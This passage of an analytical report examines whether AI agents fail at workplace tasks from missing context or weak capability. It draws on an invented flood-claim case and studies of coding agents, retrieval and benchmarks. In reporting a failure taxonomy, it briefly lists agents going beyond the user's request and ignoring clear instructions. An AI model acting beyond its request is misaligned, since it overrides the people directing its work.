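# Missing context or limited capability: why AI agents fail at complex professional work, and what human review can catch

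## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files and code, whereas a plain chatbot writes a single reply. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, with surprisingly uneven results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that an AI system recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Yet agents still fail at much professional work that doesn't require brilliance, such as editing a video to someone's taste or applying the right version of an expense policy.

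People who build and buy AI agents disagree about why they fail at complex professional work. Some think the agent lacks information that the people around it have. Others think it has the information, or could get it, but doesn't reliably find it, apply it or reason from it. The cause affects what a company should do next. If agents lack information, the company should spend money on improving its records and the agents' access to information. But those improvements will help less than expected if the problem is capability, in which case the company needs a better model or more people on the work.

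### A refused flood claim

An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. An insurer uses an agent to decide property claims. Its manual requires a claim to arrive within 30 days of the damage. A river floods a town on 3 March, and the claims manager waives that limit for flood victims, who now have 90 days. A woman whose ground floor stood under water files her claim on 12 May, 70 days after the flood. The agent refuses it as late. At least five different histories could lie behind that refusal:

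1. Nobody wrote the waiver down. The manager announced it in a meeting, and the staff who were there have applied it ever since.
2. The manager sent the waiver by email, and it sits in a mailbox that the agent has no permission to open.
3. The waiver is in a shared folder that the agent can open. The agent read the manual, found a clear rule there and never searched the folder.
4. The agent opened the waiver, read it and applied the 30-day rule anyway.
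5. The agent applied the waiver but miscounted, and made the 70 days 100.

The woman gets the same letter whichever way the agent fails. If the waiver exists only in people's memories or in a closed mailbox, the agent was missing information that it could not have worked out from the manual, though it might have asked if it suspected a gap. If the agent read the waiver and disregarded it, or could not count from March to May, it lacked capability, and more documents would not have helped.

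The disputed case is the one in which the agent didn't search the folder containing the waiver. Someone who builds search systems will probably say that the insurer should have given the agent the waiver. Someone who compares the agent with a good claims handler will say that a handler who knows about the flood looks for special instructions. Both descriptions are accurate, but they disagree about who was responsible for getting the document to the agent. A surprising amount of the wider argument depends on cases like this.

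### How information reaches an agent

The model's training data contained nothing about this insurer's waiver, so the agent has to get those details from *context*, the task-specific information it has or can reach while it works. *Capability* is what the model can do with the information available to it, including finding the relevant part, applying it and reasoning from it.

The *harness* is the software that connects the model to the company. It gives the model its tools, files and memory and runs its steps. The model only takes in material and produces output. At each step, the harness assembles the input from the instructions, the work so far and the results of earlier searches. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it, adds its text to the input and runs the model again. This continues until the model produces a final answer. The harness also enforces permissions,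 so the closed mailbox in the flood case is unrelated to the model's capability.

Information can reach the agent by several routes, and the route affects whether the agent would see the waiver. The simplest route is the prompt, the text the agent receives at the start. The insurer could paste the waiver there if somebody foresaw that it would matter. The agent can also open files itself, but it has to decide which ones to open. With retrieval, a program searches a large collection for passages related to the request and gives the agent the best matches. A search for "claim deadline" would very likely return the page of the manual but could easily miss a memo headed "Arrangements for the river district". Other tools let the agent query a database or run a calculation. A good harness can make up for a weakness in the model, as a date calculator would have done here by preventing the miscount.

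The last route is to ask a person, which is the only way to find out about a waiver that nobody wrote down. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that its rivals Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. An agent with these features may still not ask at the right moment.

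Practitioners call choosing and arranging all this material "context engineering". Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, expects it to stay hard however good the models become, because people are already intelligent and still have trouble conveying instructions to one another. He is editing a handbook on the subject, so he has some stake in its future, but his observation about people seems right.

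An *edge case* is one that the usual rules either do not cover or handle wrongly. It may not look unusual. The flood claim is an edge case, but on the form it looks like any other late claim.

### Three positions on the main limit

Many people think information is the main limit. A cautious version of this view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) looked at the length of business customers' inputs to Claude and of its outputs. They inferred that complex uses "might be constrained more by access to information" than by the models' capabilities.

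*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay written soon after the release of GPT-5, gives a fuller argument. It divides a task into a specification (what a correct result must satisfy), the context, and a solver (the model with its tools). An International Mathematical Olympiad problem has a complete specification and needs no local context, so any failure comes from the solver. Good slides for a board meeting, by contrast, depend on the company's strategy, the money it has left, what the directors heard last time and which topics are taboo. That information is scattered across documents, inboxes and people's heads. The essay's guess is that a model ten times smarter, given the same context, would make slightly better slides, but not great ones.

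A reader's comment under the essay is probably the best reply to it. The reader points out that people also get vague instructions and incomplete context, but they infer much of what is missing and use feedback to improve a disappointing result over a few rounds. If a model still falls short after the same feedback, the reader argues, it lacks intelligence rather than context. This does not refute the essay, because nobody can infer a waiver from a manual that does not mention it. But missing context explains a failure only if a competent person in the same position could not have filled the gap.

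Consultancies, software vendors and investors make the information argument more boldly. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues in *Why context is the real bottleneck for AI agents* (2026) that companies should capture their "tribal knowledge", meaning what staff know but have never recorded. In *An Agent Walks Into a Bar*, Colwell, of the software company Workday, describes an agent that approves the whole bill for a team dinner under a global policy it found on a shared drive. But a regional addendum governs the case, and two of the six diners are contingent workers with a lower daily allowance. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gives a similar example in *your data agents need context*, in which revenue figures sit in several tables. The finance team uses one and the data team maintains others, but nobody has given the agent the definition it needs to choose between them.

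These stories are plausible, and the dinner bill is very close to the flood claim. But the companies telling them have something to sell. Workday sells business software and Thoughtworks sells advice. IBM, which sells data systems, published *Enterprise AI is drowning in data, but starving for context* (Anderson, 2026). MIT Technology Review's *Making the case for context-aware AI* (2026) is a sponsored article carrying the branding of Celonis, which sells software for analysing business processes. Anthropic also has an interest, because model makers benefit when customers look for the fault in their own records. These interests don't make the companies' claim false, but they do explain why it is so much more common than experiments that test it.

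The boldest version also has a logical problem. In *Context is All Your Company Needs*, Boyer (2026), who runs a financial start-up, writes that models are now good enough for the vast majority of knowledge work. When people report otherwise, he argues, it almost always means that they did not give the model the right context. Read strictly, this claim counts nearly every failure as evidence of missing context, whatever actually happened, including the failure of the agent that read the waiver and ignored it.

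That agent is the main evidence for the view that models use supplied information poorly. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a test called CL-bench, in which the supplied material contains all the new knowledge a task needs. The best of the ten models they tried, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. They argue that context engineering has concentrated on what to supply and how to organise it, and has neglected whether models can learn from what they get. GPT-5.1 is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents, but the argument does not depend on it.

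Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, argue instead that models fail because they do not notice what information is missing. In their account, an agent that does well with complete instructions makes a confident guess when instructions are incomplete, although it should stop and ask. In the flood case, that agent sees a run of late claims from one town and does not consider whether anybody has made an arrangement. Trinh and colleagues say such an agent lacks judgment, which they distinguish from "raw capability". The distinction is a little artificial, because if capability includes finding what a task requires, it includes noticing that something is missing.

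The three positions are more compatible than their slogans make them sound, since one insurer could experience all five kinds of failure in a single week. The disagreement is over how much of the failure in professional work each cause accounts for, and whether those shares change as models improve.

### Learning on the job

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) makes an argument that does not fall on either side of the dispute. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at such work. He was more troubled that they did not improve. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compared working with the models to teaching the saxophone by letting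 a student make one attempt, sending her away and giving written notes on her mistakes to the next student, who has never played either.

Models did adapt within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph, the next suggestions were better, but the gain was lost when the session ended. Summaries carried over only part of it. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

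If he is right, missing information and limited capability are partly the same problem. The claims handler knew about the waiver because she was at work when the manager announced it, and she remembered. An agent that cannot accumulate experience will always lack context that its colleagues never thought to write down, and the gap will look like a fault in the company's records.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel's argument, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Patel set out the case against his own view in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employees often need six months before they are worth their pay. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window (the amount of material it can take in at once), it might not need to learn in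 any deeper sense. Patel doubted that this would scale. People compress experience into intuitions rather than keeping a transcript of every working day, and he thought models would have to do something similar by changing their weights, the numbers that training sets.

Patel's forecasts have since changed a lot, but his diagnosis has hardly changed. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models are less productive because they can't learn, and said of GPT-6 that it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

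### Leaving the exceptions to people

Whatever the mix of causes, some errors will remain, and the usual proposal is for people to review the exceptions. Patel's 2025 essay describes a tax agent imagined by two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. It would go through email and purchases, chase missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask for approval "on the edge cases" and file the return. Patel doubted that this would be possible by the end of 2026, as they predicted, and bet on 2028, but he did not question the plan to have the agent do the work and a person approve the edge cases.

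The case for it is that reviewers have limited attention. Bolling (2026), who heads an investor-relations technology company, argues in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that attention is scarcer than information, and that companies should decide at which points in a workflow a person has to be involved and not merely notified. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a week and an experienced examiner can review 50 properly. If she had to read them all, she would have to skim. If the agent settles the routine claims and passes on the 50 strange ones, she can read each of those carefully, and she may know things that the agent does not. For example, if she was in the meeting where the manager announced the waiver, she could correct the refusal immediately.

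She can only do that if the claim reaches her. A claim that is 70 days old under a 30-day rule looks routine, and an agent that has no information about the waiver has no reason to include it among the 50.

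## What agents are not told at work

An agent can lack a fact because nobody recorded it, because the agent has no access to the record, because the record is scattered or out of date, or because the fact depends on a decision nobody has made yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which adapts accident investigation methods from fields such as aviation, similarly separates information that an agent could not reach from information that was unclear or of poor quality. Each cause needs its own remedy. A rule that exists only in someone's memory can be recovered by interviewing staff but not by a better search tool, while an agent locked out of a mailbox needs permission to read it.

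### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how, and much professional skill is similarly hard to put into words. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) recounts a study of a hospital where several AI tools disappointed the organisation despite strong accuracy scores. Managers eventually traced the problem to a gap between the facts experts know and their much richer understanding of how to do the work, which formal labels can miss.

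Most unwritten knowledge is more mundane. The manager could have written down the flood waiver in one sentence but never did. Software has many such cases. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent whose task depended on two undocumented agreements between parts of a program. The agent never looked for them, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected anything was missing. It submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

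Even when people can state what they know, someone has to ask them or give them time to write it down. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge inside organisations, says knowledge goes unshared mostly because people are too busy to explain it and remote teams have fewer of the informal conversations that used to spread it. Some people also keep it to themselves on purpose. According to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026), workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect their contributions to be reused against them. Asking staff to document their jobs for an agent gives them a fairly good reason to expect this.

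When people can't put a skill into words, an agent probably learns it better from examples than from questions. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* cites an assistant that learned from the conversations of successful customer-support workers. Its rollout to more than 5,000 support staff spread those workers' habits to their colleagues, although nobody had written the habits down as rules. This works only where the job produces transcripts and the company can tell who does it well.

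Other companies try to extract expertise directly. In *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a Chinese company combined interviews with the work records of 20 practitioners and turned 1,576 files into 23,024 records of individual experience. Those counts don't measure whether agents work better with the records. Even accurate notes may not be enough, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) traced a set of near-miss failures to faulty implementation rather than missing facts.

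### Records the agent cannot open

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers twelve companies that use or test agents in software development. Confidentiality rules limited what information could leave their premises, and one cloud-hosted system could reach only the files that were also in the cloud. A company can grant access or move the files. It can also run a model on its own machines so that confidential material never leaves, but in the study this often meant using a smaller, less capable model.

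A company can therefore choose a smaller, less capable model so that it can give the model confidential files. If the model then fails despite having all the files, an observer would reasonably blame the model, even though the company chose it because of a confidentiality rule.

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to send the work to someone who already has access to the missing information. *EAIR* (2026) simulated workflows in which agents and other participants handle company business together. In 149 of 240 runs of a contract review, the workflow routed the contract away from the reviewer who could see the relevant policy, and the system caught the decisive problem less often in those runs. The simulation doesn't measure how often real companies make this mistake, but a real company could plausibly make it.

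### Scattered and outdated records

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. It is dispersed among many people, and no central planner can gather it all, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot.

Company records have a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Agentic AI in Industry* reports that code, documentation, requirements and regulations were kept in sources that different groups maintained independently. An engineer checking a braking system might need the current requirement from one database, the design from a second and the regulation from a third, and last year's requirement would look just as official as the current one.

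Searching across sources helps, as does making someone responsible for marking which version is in force. The companies' experience suggests that search alone isn't enough. A retrieval system that linked material from different sources improved the results, but people still had to define in advance which knowledge belonged to each context.

A more capable agent might also notice that two documents disagree and check their dates. Missing information is therefore as hard to separate from limited capability here as it was with the unsearched folder in the flood case.

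### Decisions nobody has made

A lawyer asks an agent to draft a settlement offer before the client has decided how much to pay. The agent can suggest a figure, but no document contains the right one. Someone with the authority to set the amount has to decide, perhaps after seeing a draft.

This happens often in software. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, identifies "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, and "mind changers", who change the goal partway through. The most common users were "expert nitpickers", who kept a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. Better records would help little with mind changers, because those users didn't have the missing information at the start of the session either.

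### Anthropic's input and output data

Appel and colleagues tried to measure how much context different business tasks need. They randomly sampled 1 million transcripts from August 2025. The transcripts came from customers who use Claude through its API, which lets a company's own software call the model. These customers accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API use. Each transcript contained one input and Claude's response.

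They matched the transcripts to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation. For every task they averaged the length of the inputs, including instructions and attached files, and the length of the outputs. They then divided each figure by the average across all tasks, so an input index of 1.5 means inputs 50% longer than average. Across roughly 2,050 tasks, the best-fitting line was:

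ln(output index) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input index)

The 0.38 is an *elasticity*. A task with 1% more input has 0.38% more output on average, and a task with twice the input has about 30% more.

Appel and colleagues rely on two assumptions to get from this line to the claim that access to information might limit complex uses more than capability does. The first is that customers send only as much context as the task needs, because they pay for both input and output. The second is that longer outputs indicate more complex work. On those assumptions, complex tasks need more context, and companies that can't assemble it will struggle to use AI for them. Restructuring part of a program is one of their easy cases, because the code is already in one repository. A sales strategy for an important customer is harder, since some of the information it requires is in the heads of account executives,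 marketers and outside contacts.

I would be cautious about nearly every step of this argument, and the report's own results give reasons for doubt. Appel and colleagues found that customers were not very sensitive to price. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use. Customers who care this little about cost may well paste in a whole document when two pages would do.

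Output length is also a rough measure of complexity. Education and library tasks had the longest outputs of the main occupational groups, ahead of computing and mathematics, perhaps just because teaching materials are long. A difficult insurance decision can require a day of reading and end in one sentence. Appel and colleagues asked Claude to summarise tasks with short, medium and long outputs, and the summaries associated length with complexity, but that is a fairly light check.

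The elasticity is easy to misread too. Appel and colleagues conclude that complex tasks require "disproportionately more context". If we simply turn their line around, doubling the output seems to require about six times the input. But we can't turn a fitted line around when the points are widely scattered, and here differences in input length account for only 29% of the variation in output length (R² = 0.294). To predict input from output, the slope is R² divided by the original slope:

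0.294 / 0.382 ≈ 0.77

So tasks with twice the output have about 70% more input on average. That is more context, but less than proportionally more.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Translating a long document takes a long input and produces a long output, whether or not the task is complex. Appel and colleagues also mention that some models perform worse with longer inputs. That would be a limit of capability, and it could help explain why output rises so slowly.

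The bigger problem is that the transcripts don't record whether Claude's answers were any good, so they can't show that extra context improved them. They also omit work that companies never gave to Claude. A company might have abandoned the sales strategy because it couldn't gather the material or because Claude wrote bad strategies, and the data would look the same. The least-used 80% of task categories made up only 10.5% of API use. Anthropic found in the next edition of the index that use was still concentrated in certain tasks, mostly related to coding, as either explanation would lead us to expect.

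### What familiarity is worth

Another approach is to compare skilled people who know a workplace with skilled people who don't. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tried this on a small scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it took five real issues from one of its own code repositories and split one in two. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix them, and had outside contractors attempt some of the same fixes. Maintainers scored the results, with 1 meaning the fix was acceptable as it stood.

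| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues. The ratios are correct, allowing for rounding, but there are only four comparisons. The smallest ratio comes from a fix that still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so the contractor would have needed longer to finish the job. The contractor on issue 9 also worked on a slightly different version.

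The contractors' extra time is perhaps more informative than the ratio. It was between 64 and 93 minutes, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. It seems more likely that contractors needed a fixed amount of time to get started in an unfamiliar codebase than that they were slower by a constant factor. If so, the ratio would be much smaller on longer jobs. One issue took a maintainer almost four hours, but there is no contractor's time to compare it with.

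Some of the gap was also unrelated to local knowledge. Contractors had to ask what DVC was (a tool for managing data files) and to be reminded of bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. The AI models had this general knowledge but had trouble with the wider codebase. In 30 attempts, no model completed issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, are now very old, so we can learn little about current agents from their scores. The comparison between people is less dated, and it suggests that an agent can look much worse beside an experienced colleague than beside an equally skilled newcomer.

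Familiarity also helped people judge the work. Maintainers scored the attempts much more consistently than contractors and averaged 3.5 minutes per attempt, compared with 8 for contractors.

In METR's other well-known study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools saved experienced developers time. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer when they could.

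Becker and colleagues list unwritten knowledge of the repository among five likely reasons that developers worked more slowly with AI tools. One developer said a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model didn't know this, and the developer found it very hard to give it that kind of context. But the evidence for this reason comes from what developers said, and the study did not measure how much the missing knowledge slowed them down.

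In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) no longer found a slowdown. It estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the estimate unreliable, partly because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. If so, the tools became useful without anyone writing down everything the developers knew, though the developers may also have become better at explaining it.

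### Missing information in everyday use

Field studies from 2026 give a better idea of how often missing information causes trouble. Interviews at least confirm that agent builders recognise the problem. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 builders of software-engineering agents and a survey of 80, and lists inaccessible tacit knowledge among six main challenges.

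Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to counting causes. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. After removing unsupported cases they had 16,118 episodes, to which the model assigned one or more causes:

- The agent failed to follow a clear instruction in 36% of episodes.
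- The developer's instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent in 15%.
- The agent acted before gathering enough information about the project in 11%.
- The conversation did not reveal the cause in 27%.

Smaller categories included going beyond the request and losing track of earlier context. Incomplete instructions and unexplained episodes together made up about 42% of the visible failures, so by these labels, most failures had other causes even if missing information caused every unexplained one.

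The labels matched the experts' agreed answers only 72% of the time, and the experts initially agreed with each other on just 65% of cases. The study also counts only failures that developers complained about in the conversation. Developers will probably object when an agent ignores an instruction from five minutes earlier, but if an agent breaks an unwritten convention and the developer quietly fixes it, that failure is not counted.

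Software is also an unusually favourable setting for agents because much of the relevant material is already in the repository. I expect missing information to account for a larger share of failures in sales or insurance, although I can't confirm that from these data.

Tang and colleagues also found that failures became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were violations of explicit constraints. If missing information were becoming the main remaining problem as models improved, that share would probably have fallen.

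*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tests what happens when agents have to find missing information themselves. The task, taken from a real company project, is to build a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. The researchers withheld requirements from the agents, much as a customer might fail to mention them to a visiting engineer. The strongest of the 15 models recovered more than 80% of these requirements, while models with publicly available weights recovered about half. Yet only 25% of the runs that went on to build the system met all three acceptance criteria. The bottlenecks included both incomplete discovery of the requirements and unreliable execution.

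## How to tell missing information from weak reasoning

The most direct way to find out why the insurer's agent refused the flood claim is to run it again with the waiver in its prompt. If it pays, the missing waiver explains the refusal. If it refuses again, it has some other problem. But agents often give different results on repeated runs, and one claim reveals little about how an agent handles thousands of others, so researchers compare success rates over many tasks.

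### Changing one thing at a time

Let S(m, i) be the share of tasks that model m completes correctly with information i. The basic experiment tests every combination of at least two models and two levels of information on the same tasks. In the *full-information condition*, the agent gets every fact the task needs, and in the partial condition, the researchers withhold some of them. Everything else has to stay the same, including the harness, the time limit and the marking.

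Suppose the insurer tries this on 100 past claims, with these invented results:

| | Partial information | Full information | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| New model | 45% | 90% | 45 points |
| Gain from the model | 15 points | 35 points | |

Full information is worth 25 points to the old model and 45 to the new one. Likewise, the new model is worth 15 points with partial information and 35 with full information. Each improvement helps more when the other is already in place, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Its size is the difference between the two gains:

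[S(new, full) − S(old, full)] − [S(new, partial) − S(old, partial)] = 35 − 15 = 20 points

Interactions like this arise when some tasks need both improvements. For example, the agent may never have seen the waiver, and the old model may also miscount the days. Neither the waiver nor a model that counts correctly is then enough on its own to fix the claim. Information alone fixes 25 of the 100 claims and the new model alone fixes 15, so at most 40 can be fixed by a single improvement, but the two together fix 60. If neither improvement ever makes a result worse, at least 20 claims must need both.

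In practice the interaction is sometimes tiny. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) scored a set of earlier runs on *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test with 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing a simple keyword search with one that matches meaning raised OpenAI's o3 from 50.8% to 66.3% and GPT-5 from 58.3% to 73.0%. The better search therefore added about 15 points for both models (15.5 for o3 and 14.7 for GPT-5).

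But the 15-point gain appeared only in that harness. Hsu and colleagues then tuned the keyword search, let it return many more results and gave the agent separate tools for browsing results and opening documents. With these changes, GPT-5 scored 74.6% using keyword search, slightly more than with the tool that had seemed better.

The effect of a harness can also depend strongly on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested several harnesses on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and found that changing the harness could move a single model's score by as much as 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that two models swapped places in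 six of nine comparisons in a similar grid of models and harnesses.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a plausible reason for such results. Agents mostly repaired the existing code directly with one harness, but with another they did so only about half the time and otherwise rewrote it. Direct repairs succeeded more often. A model's skill at repairs therefore adds little to its score in a harness that steers it towards rewriting.

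### Why one percentage misleads

In the insurer's table, success rises from 30% with the old model and partial information to 90% with the new model and full information. How much of that 60-point gain is due to information depends on which change comes first. If the insurer improves its records first, the added information raises success by 25 points and the new model adds 35. If it buys the new model first, the model adds 15 points and the information adds 45.

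Averaged over the two orders, information contributes (25 + 45) / 2 = 35 points and the model contributes (15 + 35) / 2 = 25, while 10% of claims still fail. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It's a reasonable way to divide credit, since it favours neither order and the parts add up to the whole gain. But it's a poor guide to what to buy, because an insurer that keeps the old model will gain 25 points from better records, not 35.

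Percentages of failures are even more slippery. All of the following are correct readings of the same table:

- The old model fails on 70 claims with partial information, and full information rescues 25 of them, or 36%.
- The new model fails on 55 claims with partial information, and full information rescues 45 of them, or 82%.
- The old model fails on 45 claims with full information, and the new model rescues 35 of them, or 78%.

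A company selling document search could announce that 82% of failures are due to missing context, and a company selling models could announce that 78% are due to weak models. Both numbers would be accurate, because a failure that needs better context and a better model to fix can count towards either figure, depending on which improvement is already in place.

In the same table, the gain from information rose from 25 to 45 points because the model improved. So even if a company finds that better records help its agents more each year, it can't conclude that models are now so good that only missing context holds them back.

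More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. It includes the interaction in the "harness share". That's legitimate, and the paper also reports the interaction separately, but one could just as well add it to the model's share. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) acknowledges that the split between model and agent design is "not uniquely determined". The researchers fitted eight statistical models with different assumptions and chose the one that predicted best.

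Some studies give results for only one row of the table. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) uses synthetic accounting cases in which an agent has to work out why a payment doesn't match the company's other records. The evidence is spread over invoices, approvals, ledger entries and bank transactions. A search by similarity of meaning found less than 1% of the records needed, and the model diagnosed 2.05% of 439 cases correctly. A search that followed the recorded links between transactions found 78% of the records, and the same model diagnosed 72.44% of the cases correctly.

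This is good evidence that the search method had a very large effect. But the experiment never changed the model, so it can't support Ghawate's conclusion that retrieval "rather than model capability" determines most of the performance. The experiment also started from a poor search that gave the model almost no information. With that search, the model's answer in 428 of the 439 cases was that it had insufficient evidence, which was probably correct.

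### Sorting failures by what the agent had

Running every combination is expensive, and a company often has only a set of failures to work from. It can still ask whether the agent had the information it needed in each case.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definite procedure for checking whether a question comes with enough information to answer it. The context is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. Reaching that answer may require combining several facts, but not inventing a missing one. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

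The procedure has three steps:

1. A rater sees the question and the material, but neither the correct answer nor the model's answer, and labels the material sufficient or insufficient.
2. The model answers, and a marker records whether it was right, declined to answer or was wrong.
3. The researchers compare the results for the two kinds of material.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions by hand, then tested whether a language model could do the labelling instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. It first listed the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any arithmetic, then answered them and gave its verdict.

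The models' results on the hand-labelled questions are now out of date, but they show how the method divides errors. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages and the sizes of the two groups, 63 questions with sufficient material and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong | Wrong answers that had sufficient material |
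|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% | 9 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% | 8 of 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% | 2 of 21 |

The three models were about equally accurate when they had sufficient material. Yet GPT-4o had sufficient material for half of its wrong answers, compared with a tenth for Claude. Much of the difference comes from how readily each model guessed instead of declining to answer, so the share of errors made with sufficient material doesn't measure reasoning alone.

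Models also gave many right answers without sufficient material. On Musique, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Gemini was right 83% of the time with sufficient material and 50% of the time without it. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training. It could also guess a yes-or-no answer or choose the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In other cases, the rater had made a mistake.

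Wrong answers also had several explanations when models had sufficient material. Some models failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. Sometimes the material contradicted the official answer. Joren and colleagues found the source of the error hard to determine in many cases.

That contradiction is a serious problem for workplace use. The insurer's manual supports a definite but wrong answer about the flood claim. A rater who doesn't know about the waiver would label the manual sufficient, and the method would then count the model's refusal as an error. To avoid this, the rater has to know about the waiver and judge whether the material is enough to answer *correctly*.

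The opposite mistake is to blame missing information for an error whenever some of it was missing. Ghawate sorted the errors made with the better search into 95 retrieval failures and 15 reasoning failures. These counts alone don't show that missing evidence caused most of the errors, because the evidence was also incomplete for 254 of the 318 correct diagnoses. The model was right in 64 of 79 cases with complete evidence (81%) and in 254 of 349 cases with incomplete evidence (73%).

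If complete evidence had raised accuracy on the incomplete cases to 81% as well, the model would have got about 29 more right. This is a rough estimate, because cases with easily found records may differ in other ways, but many of the 95 failures would probably have happened even with complete evidence.

The share of errors blamed on each cause also changes when a company fixes something. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted errors by the stage of a document-search system that caused them. After they improved how the system divided and retrieved documents, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but the share blamed on the model that writes the answer rose from 33% to 54%. This was mostly because other errors fell from 560 to 246, while the model's errors rose only from 272 to 288. These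 shares are approximate, since the automatic sorting agreed with human judgments of the stage just 57.8% of the time.

### Reading the agent's trace

An agent gathers information as it works, so a single label can't describe the material it had. Its *trace*, the log of each step and result, can show whether it searched for a document, saw it in a list, opened it or used it. Hsu and colleagues recorded these stages separately. With GPT-5.5, the search returned 95% of the needed documents, but the agent opened or cited only 59%. It still answered 83.1% of questions correctly, partly because an excerpt in the search results was often enough.

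*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares two agents that used the same model but searched in different ways. The agent with a conventional search tool missed 176 questions that the other agent answered. The search tool had returned none of the key documents on 34 of these questions, some on 83, and all on 59. The model was evidently able to do the reasoning for the last 59, since it answered them with different tools. Someone sorting these failures might still blame its reasoning, because the search tool had returned every key document.

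Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, describe a more ambitious method called AgentScope. It first converts the trace into a graph in which each step has a stated purpose, an action and a result. It then runs a separate check for each of ten types of failure, such as repeating the same step or stopping too early, with a language model as the judge. Finally, it chooses the error that best explains the bad result. Two of the ten types correspond to the dispute over missing information and weak capability:

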